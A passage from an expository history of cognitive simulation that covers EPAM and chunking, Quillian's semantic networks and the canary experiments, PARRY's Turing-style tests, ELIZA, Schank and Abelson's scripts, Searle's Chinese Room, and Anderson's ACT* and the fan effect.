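| Share of all errors | 0% | 13% | 27% | 33% | 20% | 7% |

A learner who needs two trials for each syllable makes more errors at every position (1, 5, 9, 11, 7 and 3), but the shares hardly change, at 3%, 14%, 25%, 31%, 19% and 8%. The psychologists John McCrary and Walter Hunter had reported this pattern in 1953. Their error curves for easy and hard lists looked different, but nearly coincided when they plotted the errors at each position as a percentage of all errors. Feigenbaum and Simon's predicted curve came close to theirs. The fit comes from the assumptions about timing and order, not from the tree, so a theory with a quite different account of storage could make the same assumptions and predict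 the same curve.

### Chunks

EPAM also gave a definite meaning to the chunk, an idea that George Miller had made popular in 1956. A chunk is a familiar pattern that memory stores and recalls as one unit. For a reader of English, CAT is one chunk and QEJ is three. Simon and Newell put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven symbols and the time needed to store one symbol permanently at 5 to 10 seconds. If each symbol can stand for a chunk of any size, a reader should need 15 to 30 seconds to learn QEJ but only 5 to 10 to learn that CAT is on a list.

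Nobody can see a chunk, and a psychologist who counts chunks by how quickly people learn a string cannot then use the count to explain the speed. EPAM offered a way to avoid this circularity. In the program, a pattern becomes a chunk when the tree has grown a path that leads to it, and from then on the program can use the whole pattern as a single part of something larger. Its chunks therefore depend on what it has already learned, which the researcher can control and inspect.

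In 1964, Simon and Feigenbaum used EPAM III to study how similarity, familiarity and meaningfulness affect learning. Benton Underwood had found that people learn pairs more slowly when the prompts are similar, but that similarity among the answers matters much less. EPAM III showed the same pattern. The program has to tell prompts apart before it can attach the right answer to each, so it has to add more tests when the prompts are similar.

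Work on EPAM continued for decades. In 1995 Howard Richman, James Staszewski and Simon used EPAM IV to simulate a man who had trained himself to repeat about a hundred digits after hearing them once. Fernand Gobet and his colleagues developed CHREST, a descendant of EPAM, from the 1990s on. CHREST keeps EPAM's tree, but when a chunk turns up often in slightly different forms, the program adds slots for the parts that vary. Filling a slot takes a fraction of a second, compared with several seconds for learning a new chunk. This helps explain how experts remember more from a brief look than the older theory's slow rate of permanent storage would allow. Gobet and others tested CHREST mainly on chess players' memory for positions. They also used a related program, MOSAIC, to reproduce mistakes that small children make in several languages, such as "he go". CHREST never became a prominent AI system,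 and its makers continued to judge it by the data on people.

### Quillian's network of meanings

EPAM's tree leads from a thing's features to its identity. Ross Quillian, who also wrote his thesis under Simon at Carnegie, studied the opposite direction, from a word to everything a person knows about what it means. In *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) asked what format could store the meanings of words so that a machine could use them in a human-like way. His model left out the feelings that words arouse, and it did not learn; a trained adult built its memory by hand, largely from a dictionary.

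Quillian's memory is a network of nodes joined by labelled links. Each meaning of a word has one "type" node, which stands at the head of its definition. The definition consists of "token" nodes, each of which points to the type node of some other word. For example, the network needs only one definition of "typewriter", and the definitions of "machine" and "office" can both point to it. The links between tokens record how the parts of a definition fit together, for instance that one word modifies another or that a subject stands in some relation to an object.

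Quillian defined a full concept as everything reachable from a type node by following its pointers, then the pointers in each definition they led to, and so on. He imagined asking a person to say everything he knew about machines, and then to elaborate on each statement. The person would start by saying that people make machines and that machines have moving parts. Days later he might get to the stop that keeps a typewriter's carriage from flying off. Quillian thought that memory could hold so much only by avoiding repetition, so it would store a fact only when it could not infer that fact from others. Psychologists later called this principle cognitive economy.

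Quillian's program compared pairs of words by searching outward from both until the searches met, and then composed an English sentence about the connection. For "cry" and "comfort" the searches met at "sad", since crying makes a sad sound and comforting makes someone less sad. Quillian offered this as a simulation of how people compare meanings, but he did not measure people doing it in this part of the thesis. In the second part he returned to his teachers' method and analysed the think-aloud protocol of one woman as she translated a text into the network's format.

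Quillian wanted one design to serve as both a computer system and a theory. The subtitle of *The Teachable Language Comprehender* (1969) calls his next project both a simulation program and a theory of language. *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net*, a report from his employer, the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, proposed the network both as a useful way to store any large body of facts in a computer and as a theory of human long-term memory.

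### Does a canary have skin?

The psychologist Allan Collins saw that the theory made a prediction about time, and he and Quillian tested it in 1969 using a hierarchical network. "Canary" links up to "bird", and "bird" to "animal". Each fact is attached at the most general level where it holds, so "can sing" belongs to canaries, "can fly" to birds and "has skin" to animals. An exception, such as the ostrich's inability to fly, is attached to the ostrich and overrides the general fact.

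On this theory, a person who reads "a canary can sing" finds the fact at once. To confirm "a canary has skin", the person has to move up from canary to bird and from bird to animal. Each move should take time. Collins and Quillian showed people short sentences, had them press one button for true and another for false, and measured how long they took. Poplog's *What Are Semantic Networks?*, a teaching text, gives the approximate average times for the true sentences:

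| Moves up the hierarchy | Sentence about a property | Seconds | Sentence about a category | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A canary can sing | 1.30 | A canary is a canary | 1.00 |
| 1 | A canary can fly | 1.38 | A canary is a bird | 1.17 |
| 2 | A canary has skin | 1.47 | A canary is an animal | 1.23 |

Response times rose with every move, in both columns. Baylor University's laboratory manual, *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, gives an increase of about 75 thousandths of a second per move. The gap between "a canary is a canary" and "a canary is a bird" is much larger, at 0.17 seconds, but anyone can accept the first sentence by noticing the repeated word, without using any knowledge of canaries. Collins and Quillian concluded that precise predictions were impossible for false sentences, because people can reject a statement such as "a shark plays basketball" on too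 many different grounds.

This test was more demanding than the comparison of GPS with one student, because the theory predicted the order of the times and the experiment could have contradicted it. But the test also assumed that animals were arranged in a particular hierarchy, an assumption Quillian had not made in his thesis, where he wrote that the network had "no predetermined hierarchy of superclasses and subclasses". The experiment therefore tested his principle of economy and that arrangement together.

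### Familiarity and typicality

People often mention that canaries sing but rarely that they have skin, so "a canary can sing" and "a canary has skin" differ in more than their place in a hierarchy. Carol Conrad examined this in 1972. She asked people to describe things such as canaries, birds and animals, counted how often they mentioned each property, and used the counts to choose sentences for a timing experiment. How often people mentioned a property predicted response times better than its supposed distance in the hierarchy did. When she compared properties that people mentioned equally often, the effect of distance largely disappeared. Her results suggest that people store many facts directly with the things they know well, even when they could infer those facts.

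In 1973, Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith questioned the results for sentences about categories. In the hierarchy, "mammal" lies between "dog" and "animal", so people should confirm "a dog is a mammal" faster than "a dog is an animal", but they were slower. People also confirmed that a robin is a bird faster than that a goose is, although both are one link below "bird". They responded faster when the two concepts were rated as more closely related. Psychologists call the faster responses to typical examples the typicality effect, and a hierarchy with links of equal length cannot produce it.

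Smith, Shoben and Rips proposed a rival account in 1974, with no hierarchy in memory. In their feature comparison model, each concept is a list of features. A person asked whether a robin is a bird compares the two lists and quickly says yes if they overlap a lot or no if they hardly overlap. If the overlap is moderate, the person checks the features that define a bird, which takes longer. This explains why people are slower to confirm that a goose is a bird than that a robin is. It also explains why they need more time to reject "a bat is a bird" than "a desk is a bird", a difference the hierarchy did not predict.

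### The reply of 1975

Collins and Elizabeth Loftus answered the critics in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (1975). They kept the network but dropped the assumption that all links were the same length. When someone reads a word, its node becomes active, and the activity spreads along the links to other nodes, fading as it goes. It travels more easily along strong links than weak ones. "Dog" may be linked to "animal" directly as well as through "mammal". To judge whether a sentence is true, a person adds up evidence for and against it until there is enough of either. These additions let Collins and Loftus account for the results of Conrad, Rips and his colleagues, and several others.

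They also argued that critics had misunderstood Quillian, and that he had never claimed that memory stores each fact in only one place. They said his theory was meant to show how to build human semantic structure into a computer, not to explain data. This account is hard to reconcile with Quillian's thesis, which Conrad had read fairly. Quillian wrote there that human memory seems to "only contain stored facts when these cannot otherwise be generated or inferred", and that the test of his model was whether it could account for known behaviour and lead to new data.

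The revision made the theory's claims about the hierarchy harder to refute. In 1969 a faster response to "a dog is an animal" than to "a dog is a mammal" would have been evidence against the theory. After 1975 a theorist could explain this result by adding a direct link between "dog" and "animal" or strengthening an existing one. If the only evidence for a link's strength is the response time it is supposed to explain, the theory can fit any order of response times. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring strength separately, for example by counting how often people mention a property, as Conrad did. But the predictions then depend mostly on the counts rather than on the shape of the network.

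The idea of spreading activity, however, led to new tests. If activity spreads from "doctor" to "nurse", a person who has just read "doctor" should recognise "nurse" as a word more quickly, an effect psychologists call priming. The manual from Baylor University gives typical times of about 550 thousandths of a second after "doctor" and 600 after an unrelated word. In a thesis at Simon Fraser University, Sungaila derived two further hypotheses from the theory, that activity from two words shown together should add up at a third, and that it should do so within 200 to 300 thousandths of a second. Either could have proved false. Collins and Loftus's revision was therefore progress as a theory of how one idea brings another to mind, even though it retreated from defending the hierarchy.

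### Psychologists' doubts and programmers' uses

Later experiments did not clearly favor either side. Hampton (1997) found that the time people take to place something in a category depends both on how readily they name it as a member and on how typical it is. Practice with the examples changed only the effect of how readily people named them, while making the false sentences harder to reject mainly changed the effect of typicality. He concluded that people both use stored associations and compare similarities.

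In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic tested the hierarchy under conditions meant to favour it. People already know many incidental facts about familiar animals, so the psychologists taught them invented categories instead. Three experiments used coloured shapes with nested features, families of artificial bugs, and a tree of made-up categories. In all three, response times failed to follow the hierarchy as Collins and Quillian had predicted. The predicted pattern appeared only in a fourth experiment, in which people learned the hierarchy as pairs of made-up category names. The psychologists concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason through it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

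People do reason this way about unfamiliar things. In an example from Murphy and colleagues, someone who hears that a friend has a new kind of dog called a muffelet can infer that it has four legs and may chew slippers, although neither fact is stored under "muffelet". The evidence against Collins and Quillian concerns familiar things such as canaries, whose properties people seem to know without inferring them.

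Psychologists kept the idea of spreading activity after they gave up the hierarchy. Anderson (1983) used the idea to explain retrieval in his theory of memory. He proposed that a node divides its activity among the links that leave it, so the more facts a person has learned about something, the longer each takes to retrieve.

AI researchers took up the network for other reasons. According to Poplog, Patrick Winston at MIT wrote a program that learned the concept of an arch from network-like descriptions of structures, and Jaime Carbonell adapted Quillian's networks for SCHOLAR, which taught the geography of South America. Neither researcher shared Quillian's emphasis on psychological plausibility. Hierarchies with exceptions, the part of the theory that had done worst in experiments, became a standard tool for designing databases and knowledge-based systems. A programmer who records "has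 skin" once, under "animal", saves space and has only one entry to correct, whether or not human memory is arranged that way.

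## Belief and understanding: PARRY and the story programs

Collins and Quillian timed how long people took to judge single facts, such as whether a canary can sing. People also guess what a speaker intends and fill in events that a storyteller leaves out. During the 1970s a few researchers wrote programs as theories of these abilities. One of them, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby of Stanford University, chose an abnormal case, in which a person's beliefs distort his understanding of nearly everything other people say to him.

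### A program that looks for threats

In *Artificial Paranoia* (1971), Colby, Weber and Hilf described a program, soon known as PARRY, that played a paranoid patient in a typed interview with a psychiatrist. By "paranoid" they meant a way of thinking dominated by delusions of malevolence, false beliefs that other people intend harm. They complained that most earlier accounts of paranoia were too vague for any observation to count against them.

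In their own theory, a paranoid person routinely searches remarks for hostility, which most people do not do, and so finds it where the speaker meant none. A remark that seems to threaten physical attack raises fear, and one that seems to humiliate or control raises anger. Both also raise mistrust. The person counterattacks when anger is strongest and withdraws when fear and mistrust are strongest. If the other speaker responds to a counterattack by attacking back, the two can get stuck in a quarrel.

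The program applied this theory to an imaginary post office clerk of 28 who had beaten up a bookmaker over an unpaid bet and now believed that the Mafia was after him. It checked each remark from the interviewer in a fixed order:

1. Does it suggest that the patient is mentally ill?
2. Does it mention the Mafia or something closely connected, such as killing?
3. Does it touch a sore point, such as his looks, family, religion or education?
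4. Does it mention one of eight topics, such as gambling or the police, that lead by steps to the Mafia?
5. Does it express an attitude between the two speakers, such as disbelief, or contain an apology or a threat?

When PARRY found a match for the interviewer's remark, it changed its variables for fear, anger and mistrust and usually replied immediately. If it found no match, its reply depended on those variables. If fear was high, it questioned the interviewer's motives or ended the interview. If anger was high and fear was lower, it ignored the remark and attacked the interviewer. Otherwise it tried to give an ordinary answer.

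Each variable ran from 0 to 20. A provocation moved fear or anger a set fraction r of the way to the maximum:

new level = old level + r × (20 − old level)

If r is one half, an insult raises anger from 0 to 10, and a second insult immediately afterwards raises it to 15. After every exchange, anger fell by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05, so ten harmless exchanges would bring anger from 10 to 0 and fear from 10 to 7, but would lower mistrust by at most half a point. This made the program seem to bear a grudge. Mistrust also affected how it interpreted what people said. It took an ambiguous word as a reference to the Mafia only when mistrust was high, and at those times a compliment, which normally calmed it, made it angry.

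In one interview, the psychiatrist suggested that PARRY might be paranoid about the Mafia. PARRY replied, "You want to keep me in the hospital." The psychiatrist said that mentally ill people belong in hospital, and PARRY predicted electric shocks. When the psychiatrist denied this, PARRY typed "Bye" and stopped.

Colby and colleagues said that the numbers were somewhat arbitrary and were not part of the theory. They also acknowledged that the program had no grammar and looked for key words, so it often missed the point of a question. When it had nothing else to say, it brought up its delusions or a topic that led to them. This made the program more convincing but harder to test because, as they noted, such behavior would usually pass for the rigidity of a paranoid patient.

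### The psychiatrists' verdicts

Twenty-three of the first 25 psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY called it paranoid, and the other two thought it was brain-damaged. Colby's group considered this too informal and devised a controlled test, which they described in a 1971 memo, *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues), and published in a journal in 1972. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a hospitalised paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype, without being told that either was a program, and rated the replies for paranoia from 0 to 9. The group also posted transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, of whom 33 returned usable ratings. These readers gave a non-paranoid patient almost all zeros, so they were not rating everyone on a teletype as paranoid.

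PARRY came in two versions. The strong version had the full set of delusions about the Mafia, while the weak version only hinted at them and became upset more slowly. Each of the 41 psychiatrists compared one version with one patient.

| Version of PARRY | Rated PARRY more paranoid | Rated them equal | Rated the patient more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |
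| Both | 15 | 6 | 20 |

Colby and colleagues excluded the ties and pointed out that 15 of the other 35 psychiatrists, or 43%, had rated PARRY the more paranoid. They argued that this was close enough to half to support the claim that PARRY was a good simulation. But the total is near half only because it combines a version that was usually more paranoid than the patients with one that was usually less so. The table better supports a narrower claim they also made, that changing the program's settings changed its apparent paranoia in the expected direction.

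Colleagues in AI wanted to know whether anyone could tell which patient was the program. For *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and asked them to pick out the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. To meet the objection that psychiatrists know little about computers, they sent the same pairs to 100 members of a professional computing society. Sixty-seven replied and 32 were right, so both groups did about as well as chance.

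These samples were small. The researchers calculated that the result for 41 psychiatrists was compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 66%. The readers could not ask their own questions, and the interviewers had not been trying to expose a machine. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing.

The strongest reason for doubt came from one of Colby's own experiments. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Colby and Hilf paired its interviews with real ones and sent them to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered, 34 identified the program and 35 did not. Because a program with no theory of paranoia had passed the same test, passing could not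 support the theory.

Colby and Hilf concluded that asking which patient was the machine was too coarse a test, so they asked psychiatrists to rate every reply on separate scales. The psychiatrists rated PARRY as angrier, more suspicious and more mistrustful than the patients, and worse at understanding language. But they also rated it as less deluded, with an average delusion score of 1.51 against the patients' 3.06, which was a problem for a theory that defined paranoia by its delusions.

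On the scale for disordered thought, the random version averaged 5.94, PARRY 3.78 and the patients about 3, so PARRY's rules made its replies seem less disordered than random ones. But on the scale for failing to understand language, PARRY did not differ reliably from the random version, which ignored the interviewer.

### ELIZA and the silent typewriter

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had already shown how little a program needs to seem to understand. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that searched a typed sentence for a key word, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock reply. One template matched "you" followed later by "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program discarded the opening words, kept whatever stood between "you" and "me", and produced "What makes you think I hate you". It did not use the meaning of "hate", and would have treated a nonsense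 word the same way. If the program found no key word, it made an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly turns a patient's statements back to the patient. He chose this role because a therapist may pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks. Weizenbaum added in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that people will not defend this illusion "against all odds".

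Weizenbaum did not offer ELIZA as a theory of how therapists or anyone else thinks. He wrote that a program's magic "crumbles away" once someone explains it plainly, and that he was explaining ELIZA to have that effect. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes the project as a test of whether people would attribute intelligence to the simplest possible machine. The history *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum never intended ELIZA as a chatbot, and that it reached the public through no action of his.

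In 1974 Weizenbaum replied to the PARRY tests with a parody, which Shieber (1994) quotes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Weizenbaum announced a model of infantile autism that ran on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached and responded exactly as he said an autistic patient does, "that is, not at all". He was objecting that anyone can match a person's behaviour by choosing a condition in which the person gives irrelevant answers or none. Paranoid patients often ignore a question or change the subject, so a psychiatrist who sees PARRY do this has no reason to suspect a machine. Shieber called the trick "PARRY's finesse" and found it again in a program that won a 1991 contest for human-like conversation after its author chose "whimsical conversation" as its topic.

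Weizenbaum and Colby were also enemies. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, Weizenbaum accused Colby of copying ELIZA for a therapy program, and the two fought over whether machines should treat patients. Colby thought a machine was better than no help. But the parody's argument does not depend on their quarrel, and Colby's experiment with random replies supports much of that argument.

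In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1974) responded to the main objections to the program. One was that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Colby agreed, calling this "so true as to be an A-I truism", but argued that because nobody can observe the inner mechanism, a theorist has to guess at one and then look for further evidence. Another objection, which he called a "weighty criticism", was that PARRY's ready-made sentences already sounded paranoid, which would make the theory unnecessary. He answered that something still had to choose among the sentences, and that random choice had earned worse ratings.

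That answer shows only that PARRY needed some way of choosing its replies. The random version lost both its ability to follow the conversation and its variables for fear, anger and mistrust, and either loss could have made it seem more disordered. A better comparison would have kept the keyword matching and scrambled only the three variables. If psychiatrists had then rated the replies as less like a patient's, that would have been some evidence for the emotional part of the theory.

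By 1974 Colby was describing paranoia as a strategy for avoiding humiliation. He predicted from this that patients would become less paranoid if a therapist made them less sensitive to humiliation. A trial of this prediction could have produced evidence for or against the theory that no teletype test could, but Colby reported no such trial.

### What a restaurant story leaves out

Robert Abelson, a psychologist who had helped Colby design PARRY's tests, was also working with the computer scientist Roger Schank, his colleague at Yale University, on how people understand stories. Key words are little help with a story like this one: "John went to a restaurant. He ordered lobster. He left a large tip and went home." Nearly every reader will say that John ate the lobster, although the story does not mention eating.

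In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), Schank and Abelson proposed that people can do this because they know scripts. A script is a standard sequence of actions for a familiar situation, such as eating at a restaurant. It has roles, such as customer, waiter and cook, and props, such as a menu and a bill. It also has conditions for starting (the customer is hungry and has money) and results (the customer is less hungry and has less money). The actions fall into scenes, and each action makes the next one possible. For example, a waiter cannot bring the food until the customer has ordered it.

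| Scene | What the story mentions | What the script adds |
|---|---|---|
| Entering | John went to a restaurant | He went in and sat down at a table |
| Ordering | He ordered lobster | He read a menu; a waiter took the order to the cook, who prepared the food |
| Eating | nothing | The waiter brought the lobster and John ate it |
| Leaving | He left a large tip and went home | John received a bill and paid it |

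Schank's group at Yale built this idea into SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), which was running by 1975. A parser first translated each sentence into a notation of Schank's that represented meaning with a small set of basic actions, so that "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary got a book from John" were translated the same way. The script applier then used the opening sentence to find a script, matched each later sentence to a step in it, and filled in the steps between. Finally, other parts of the program used the completed chain of events to write a longer version of the story, summarise it or answer questions about it. SAM could report that John had eaten lobster, though the story didn't mention the eating, because the script applier had added that step to the record.

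The script also explains why a writer who has mentioned a restaurant can refer to "the waiter" without first introducing one. The word "restaurant" has already brought a waiter to the reader's mind. A reference to "the plumber" in the same place would puzzle people.

Schank and Abelson meant all this as psychology, and the subtitle of their book calls it an inquiry into human knowledge structures. A script was like one of Bartlett's mental frameworks, made definite enough to run on a computer. But SAM could follow a story only if someone had written a script for it, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained that even a program with a restaurant script could not determine whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Schank's student Robert Wilensky wrote a separate program, PAM, for stories about people pursuing goals in unfamiliar situations. It was designed to infer what plan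 a character was following.

### Remembering what the story never mentioned

If readers fill in a script as SAM did, they may later confuse what they read with what they added. Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner tested this at Stanford in *Scripts in Memory for Text* (1979). They first asked students to list what people usually do at a restaurant, a lecture, a doctor's office and similar places. The lists agreed well, as they had to if people share scripts.

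They then wrote short stories about such routines, leaving some of the usual steps out of each, and asked participants to recall the stories. Participants "remembered" steps that the stories had not contained. In a further experiment, participants rated how sure they were of having read each action on a list. They gave the highest ratings to actions from the stories, lower ratings to actions that belonged to the routine but had not appeared, and the lowest to actions that did not belong to the routine.

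This supports scripts, with two reservations. SAM recorded every missing step in the same way as the steps it had read, whereas people were less sure of the missing ones. The experiments also do not show when people filled in the missing steps. A reader may infer during the story, as SAM did, that John ate the lobster, or may store only the story's own words and work out the rest when asked.

People who had read more than one story of the same kind, such as a visit to a doctor and a visit to a dentist, added more steps that the text had left out than people who had read only one, as though the stories had run together. A reader might recall that the patient in the dentist story sat in the waiting room with a magazine, when only the patient in the doctor story had done so.

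Schank and Abelson's original account of scripts did not explain this. If memory holds one complete script for doctors and another for dentists, a detail from one story cannot get into the other. Schank took the result as evidence against his own theory, and in *Dynamic Memory* (1982) he broke scripts into parts. In the new account, memory holds a single waiting-room scene for visits to doctors, dentists and lawyers, and people mix up details of different visits because they store them in the same place. Larger structures, which he called memory organisation packets, put such scenes in the right order for each kind of visit.

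Memory also had to change with experience, which the scripts in SAM never did. Schank suggested that when an event goes against expectation, people store it with the expectation that failed, and that a later failure of the same kind brings it back to mind. In one of his examples, a man complained that his wife never cooked his steak as rare as he liked. This reminded his friend of a barber who would not cut the friend's hair as short as he asked. The two events share no script, but in both a person refuses a request because it seems too extreme.

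Cognitive simulation worked here as Newell, Shaw and Simon had intended, since people's errors led Schank to change the theory. But the errors do not prove that scenes are shared. People might also confuse two complete scripts stored separately because they are so alike, as EPAM confused BOJ with BAX. The new theory was also harder to test, because Schank gave no general rule for which situations share a scene, and a theorist could decide that after seeing which ones people confuse.

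### The Chinese Room

SAM answered questions about events that the story had not mentioned. Teachers ask pupils such questions to check whether they have understood. The philosopher John Searle of the University of California, Berkeley, took Schank's programs as his example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), though he noted that Schank himself might not hold the view he was attacking. That view, which Searle called "strong AI", holds that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program thereby explains human understanding. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for stating and testing ideas about the mind.

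Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes and for passing certain characters back. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story and some questions, the characters he returns are answers, and the rules are the program. With good enough rules, his answers look like those of a native speaker. His argument runs as follows:

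1. If strong AI is true, anything that runs the right program for answering questions about Chinese stories understands the stories.
2. Searle, in the room, runs that program.
3. Searle does not understand the stories.
4. So strong AI is false, because running the program is not enough for understanding.

The third step depends on the view that a program only specifies what to do with symbols according to their form. Searle could not learn from such rules that a certain character means "hamburger". He does know what the words refer to when he answers questions about English stories, though someone outside would find his Chinese answers just as good. Searle thought the argument applied equally to ELIZA and any other program.

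Defenders of strong AI gave what Searle called the systems reply. They said that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if he does not. They compared him to a single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, which does not understand Chinese although the speaker does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

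The systems reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument. Strong AI, carefully stated, is the claim that running the program produces understanding somewhere, not necessarily in whoever carries out the steps. Searle's answer works only if a person understands everything that a system inside them understands, and his opponents can deny this. But they have trouble giving a positive reason to believe that the system understands. They can point to its good answers, but the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

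Supporters of the robot reply, which Searle attributed to researchers at Yale, conceded more to him. SAM connected "lobster" only to other symbols, but they argued that if the program controlled a robot that could see a lobster, pick it up and bring it to a table, its symbols would be linked to things as ours are. Searle replied that this already abandons strong AI, since it admits that handling symbols is not enough without the right connections to the world. He also thought the robot would not help, because if he sat inside its head, the camera would only send him more characters that he could not read. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who commented on the article, agreed that a program alone is not enough but thought Searle had gone too far, because showing that one kind of connection fails to give symbols meaning does not show that every kind fails.

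Searle's argument concerns whether a machine understands by running the program. Schank and Abelson's psychology depends only on the weaker claim that the program correctly describes some of the steps by which people understand. Searle rejected this claim too for Schank's programs, writing that nobody had given any reason to suppose that such operations on symbols contribute to human understanding. His case here is much weaker, because the room shows at most that the steps are not enough for understanding, and they could still be part of how people understand. Evidence about whether people use scripts has to come from people. Bower, Black and Turner had supplied some the year before, and part of it went against the theory.

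A program could explain how a reader knows that John ate the lobster without understanding anything about John, just as an equation can explain how the voltage falls in a discharging capacitor without holding any charge. Newell and Simon had usually claimed more, and Searle cited a 1963 article of theirs as a plain statement of the view he opposed. If he was right, they had to give up the idea that their programs were thinking, but they could still compare the student's protocol with the trace of GPS and ask how well the two agreed.

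## One program for the whole mind: ACT and Soar

GPS could not memorise syllables, EPAM could not follow a story, and SAM could not do logic, although one person can do all three. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) complained that experimental psychology was similarly fragmented. He thought the symposium papers he had agreed to comment on were excellent, but he could not see how they would ever combine into a single account.

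Newell listed 59 effects that psychologists had discovered and were studying one by one, including the serial position effect, Luchins's experiments on set, and Collins and Quillian's hierarchy. He also listed 24 either-or questions behind the experiments, such as whether people forget because memories decay or because new material interferes with them. In the parlour game Twenty Questions, each yes or no brings the player closer to the answer, but Newell thought psychologists never got a yes or no to their questions. After 18 years and hundreds of papers, for example, they still disagreed about why people who hear different items in each ear find it harder to report them in some orders than in others.

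He blamed this partly on people using different methods for the same task. A psychologist who does not know a person's method cannot predict what the person will do, and an average over several methods may describe nobody. Suppose ten people each learn a fact all at once, one on the first trial, another on the second, and so on. Their average score rises by 10 percentage points a trial, as though everyone were learning gradually.

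The other gap was the control structure, the programmers' term for whatever determines which process runs next. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's influential 1968 model described the stores of human memory precisely, but they had to invent a separate control structure for every task they applied it to. Newell argued that as long as theorists can do that, someone can always propose another way people might have done the task.

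Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write complete programs that perform the experimental task, focus all their studies on one complex task such as chess, or build a single program that follows the instructions for many different experiments. The third remedy requires a cognitive architecture, a fixed structure of memories and processes that a mind uses for all its tasks.

### How a production system works

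The production system was the only model of human control Newell knew of that was definite enough. He and Simon had already used it to reproduce think-aloud protocols. It has a working memory, which holds the current goal and whatever else the person has in mind, and a long-term store of rules, each with a condition and an action. On every cycle the system compares the conditions with working memory, selects a rule that matches, and carries out its action. The action usually changes working memory, so different rules match on the next cycle.

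Three rules are enough for a child who adds by counting up:

1. If the goal is to add two numbers and there is no count yet, set the count to the first number and the steps left to the second.
2. If the goal is to add and the number of steps left is more than 0, raise the count by 1 and lower the steps left by 1.
3. If the goal is to add and the number of steps left is 0, say the count and drop the goal.

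For 4 + 2, the system runs for four cycles.

| Cycle | Working memory at the start | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal: add 4 and 2 | 1 | count 4, steps left 2 |
| 2 | goal, count 4, steps left 2 | 2 | count 5, steps left 1 |
| 3 | goal, count 5, steps left 1 | 2 | count 6, steps left 0 |
| 4 | goal, count 6, steps left 0 | 3 | says "6" and drops the goal |

The contents of memory, not the order of the rules, determine the order of the steps. If every cycle takes the same time, a theorist can also predict how much longer the child will need for 4 + 5, which takes seven cycles.

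An older child who remembers the answer has a fourth rule: if the goal is to add 4 and 2, say "6" and drop the goal. The programmer can add this rule without changing the other three, which also appealed to the builders of expert systems. But now two rules match on the first cycle, and the system needs a principle for choosing between them, such as preferring the more specific rule. That principle is part of the architecture, so the theorist has to use the same one for arithmetic, chess and everything else.

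### ACT* and the fan effect

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie-Mellon University, set out a theory of this kind in his 1983 book *The Architecture of Cognition*. His architecture, ACT*, stores skills as production rules. It stores facts in a separate network, where activity spreads much as it does in Collins and Loftus's theory. A rule can use a fact only when the fact is active enough, so the theory has to account for how long people take to retrieve facts.

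Anderson reviewed his experiments on this question in *Science* the same year. In the first, people memorised 26 sentences such as "A doctor is in the bank" and "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. Once they could recall everything perfectly, the participants saw sentences on a screen and pressed a key to show whether they had studied each one. They took an average of 1.17 seconds to recognise a sentence whose place appeared in no other sentence, 1.20 seconds if the place appeared in two sentences, and 1.25 seconds if it appeared in three. The number of sentences about the person had about the same effect. Anderson called this the fan effect, after the links that fan out from a concept.

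To see how ACT* produces the fan effect, suppose each concept in the test sentence divides one unit of activity equally among its links. If "doctor" and "bank" each appear in one sentence, the fact linking them receives 1 + 1 = 2 units. If "lawyer" and "park" each appear in two, the fact linking them receives only ½ + ½ = 1 unit, and takes longer to become active enough for the person to recognise it. Person and place have roughly equal effects, which counts against the rival theory that people search memory from just one of the two words, because then only that word's links should matter.

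The theory implies that experts should be the slowest to retrieve any fact about their subject, because they know the most facts about it. Yet people took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds to confirm it of the less famous Birch Bayh. Anderson attributed the difference to practice. He had people recognise the same sentences five days a week for five weeks, until they had seen each one 600 times. Recognition times fell towards the same limit of 0.36 seconds whether or not the sentences shared words, so with enough practice the fan effect would disappear. He concluded that a well-practised concept can send out more activity.

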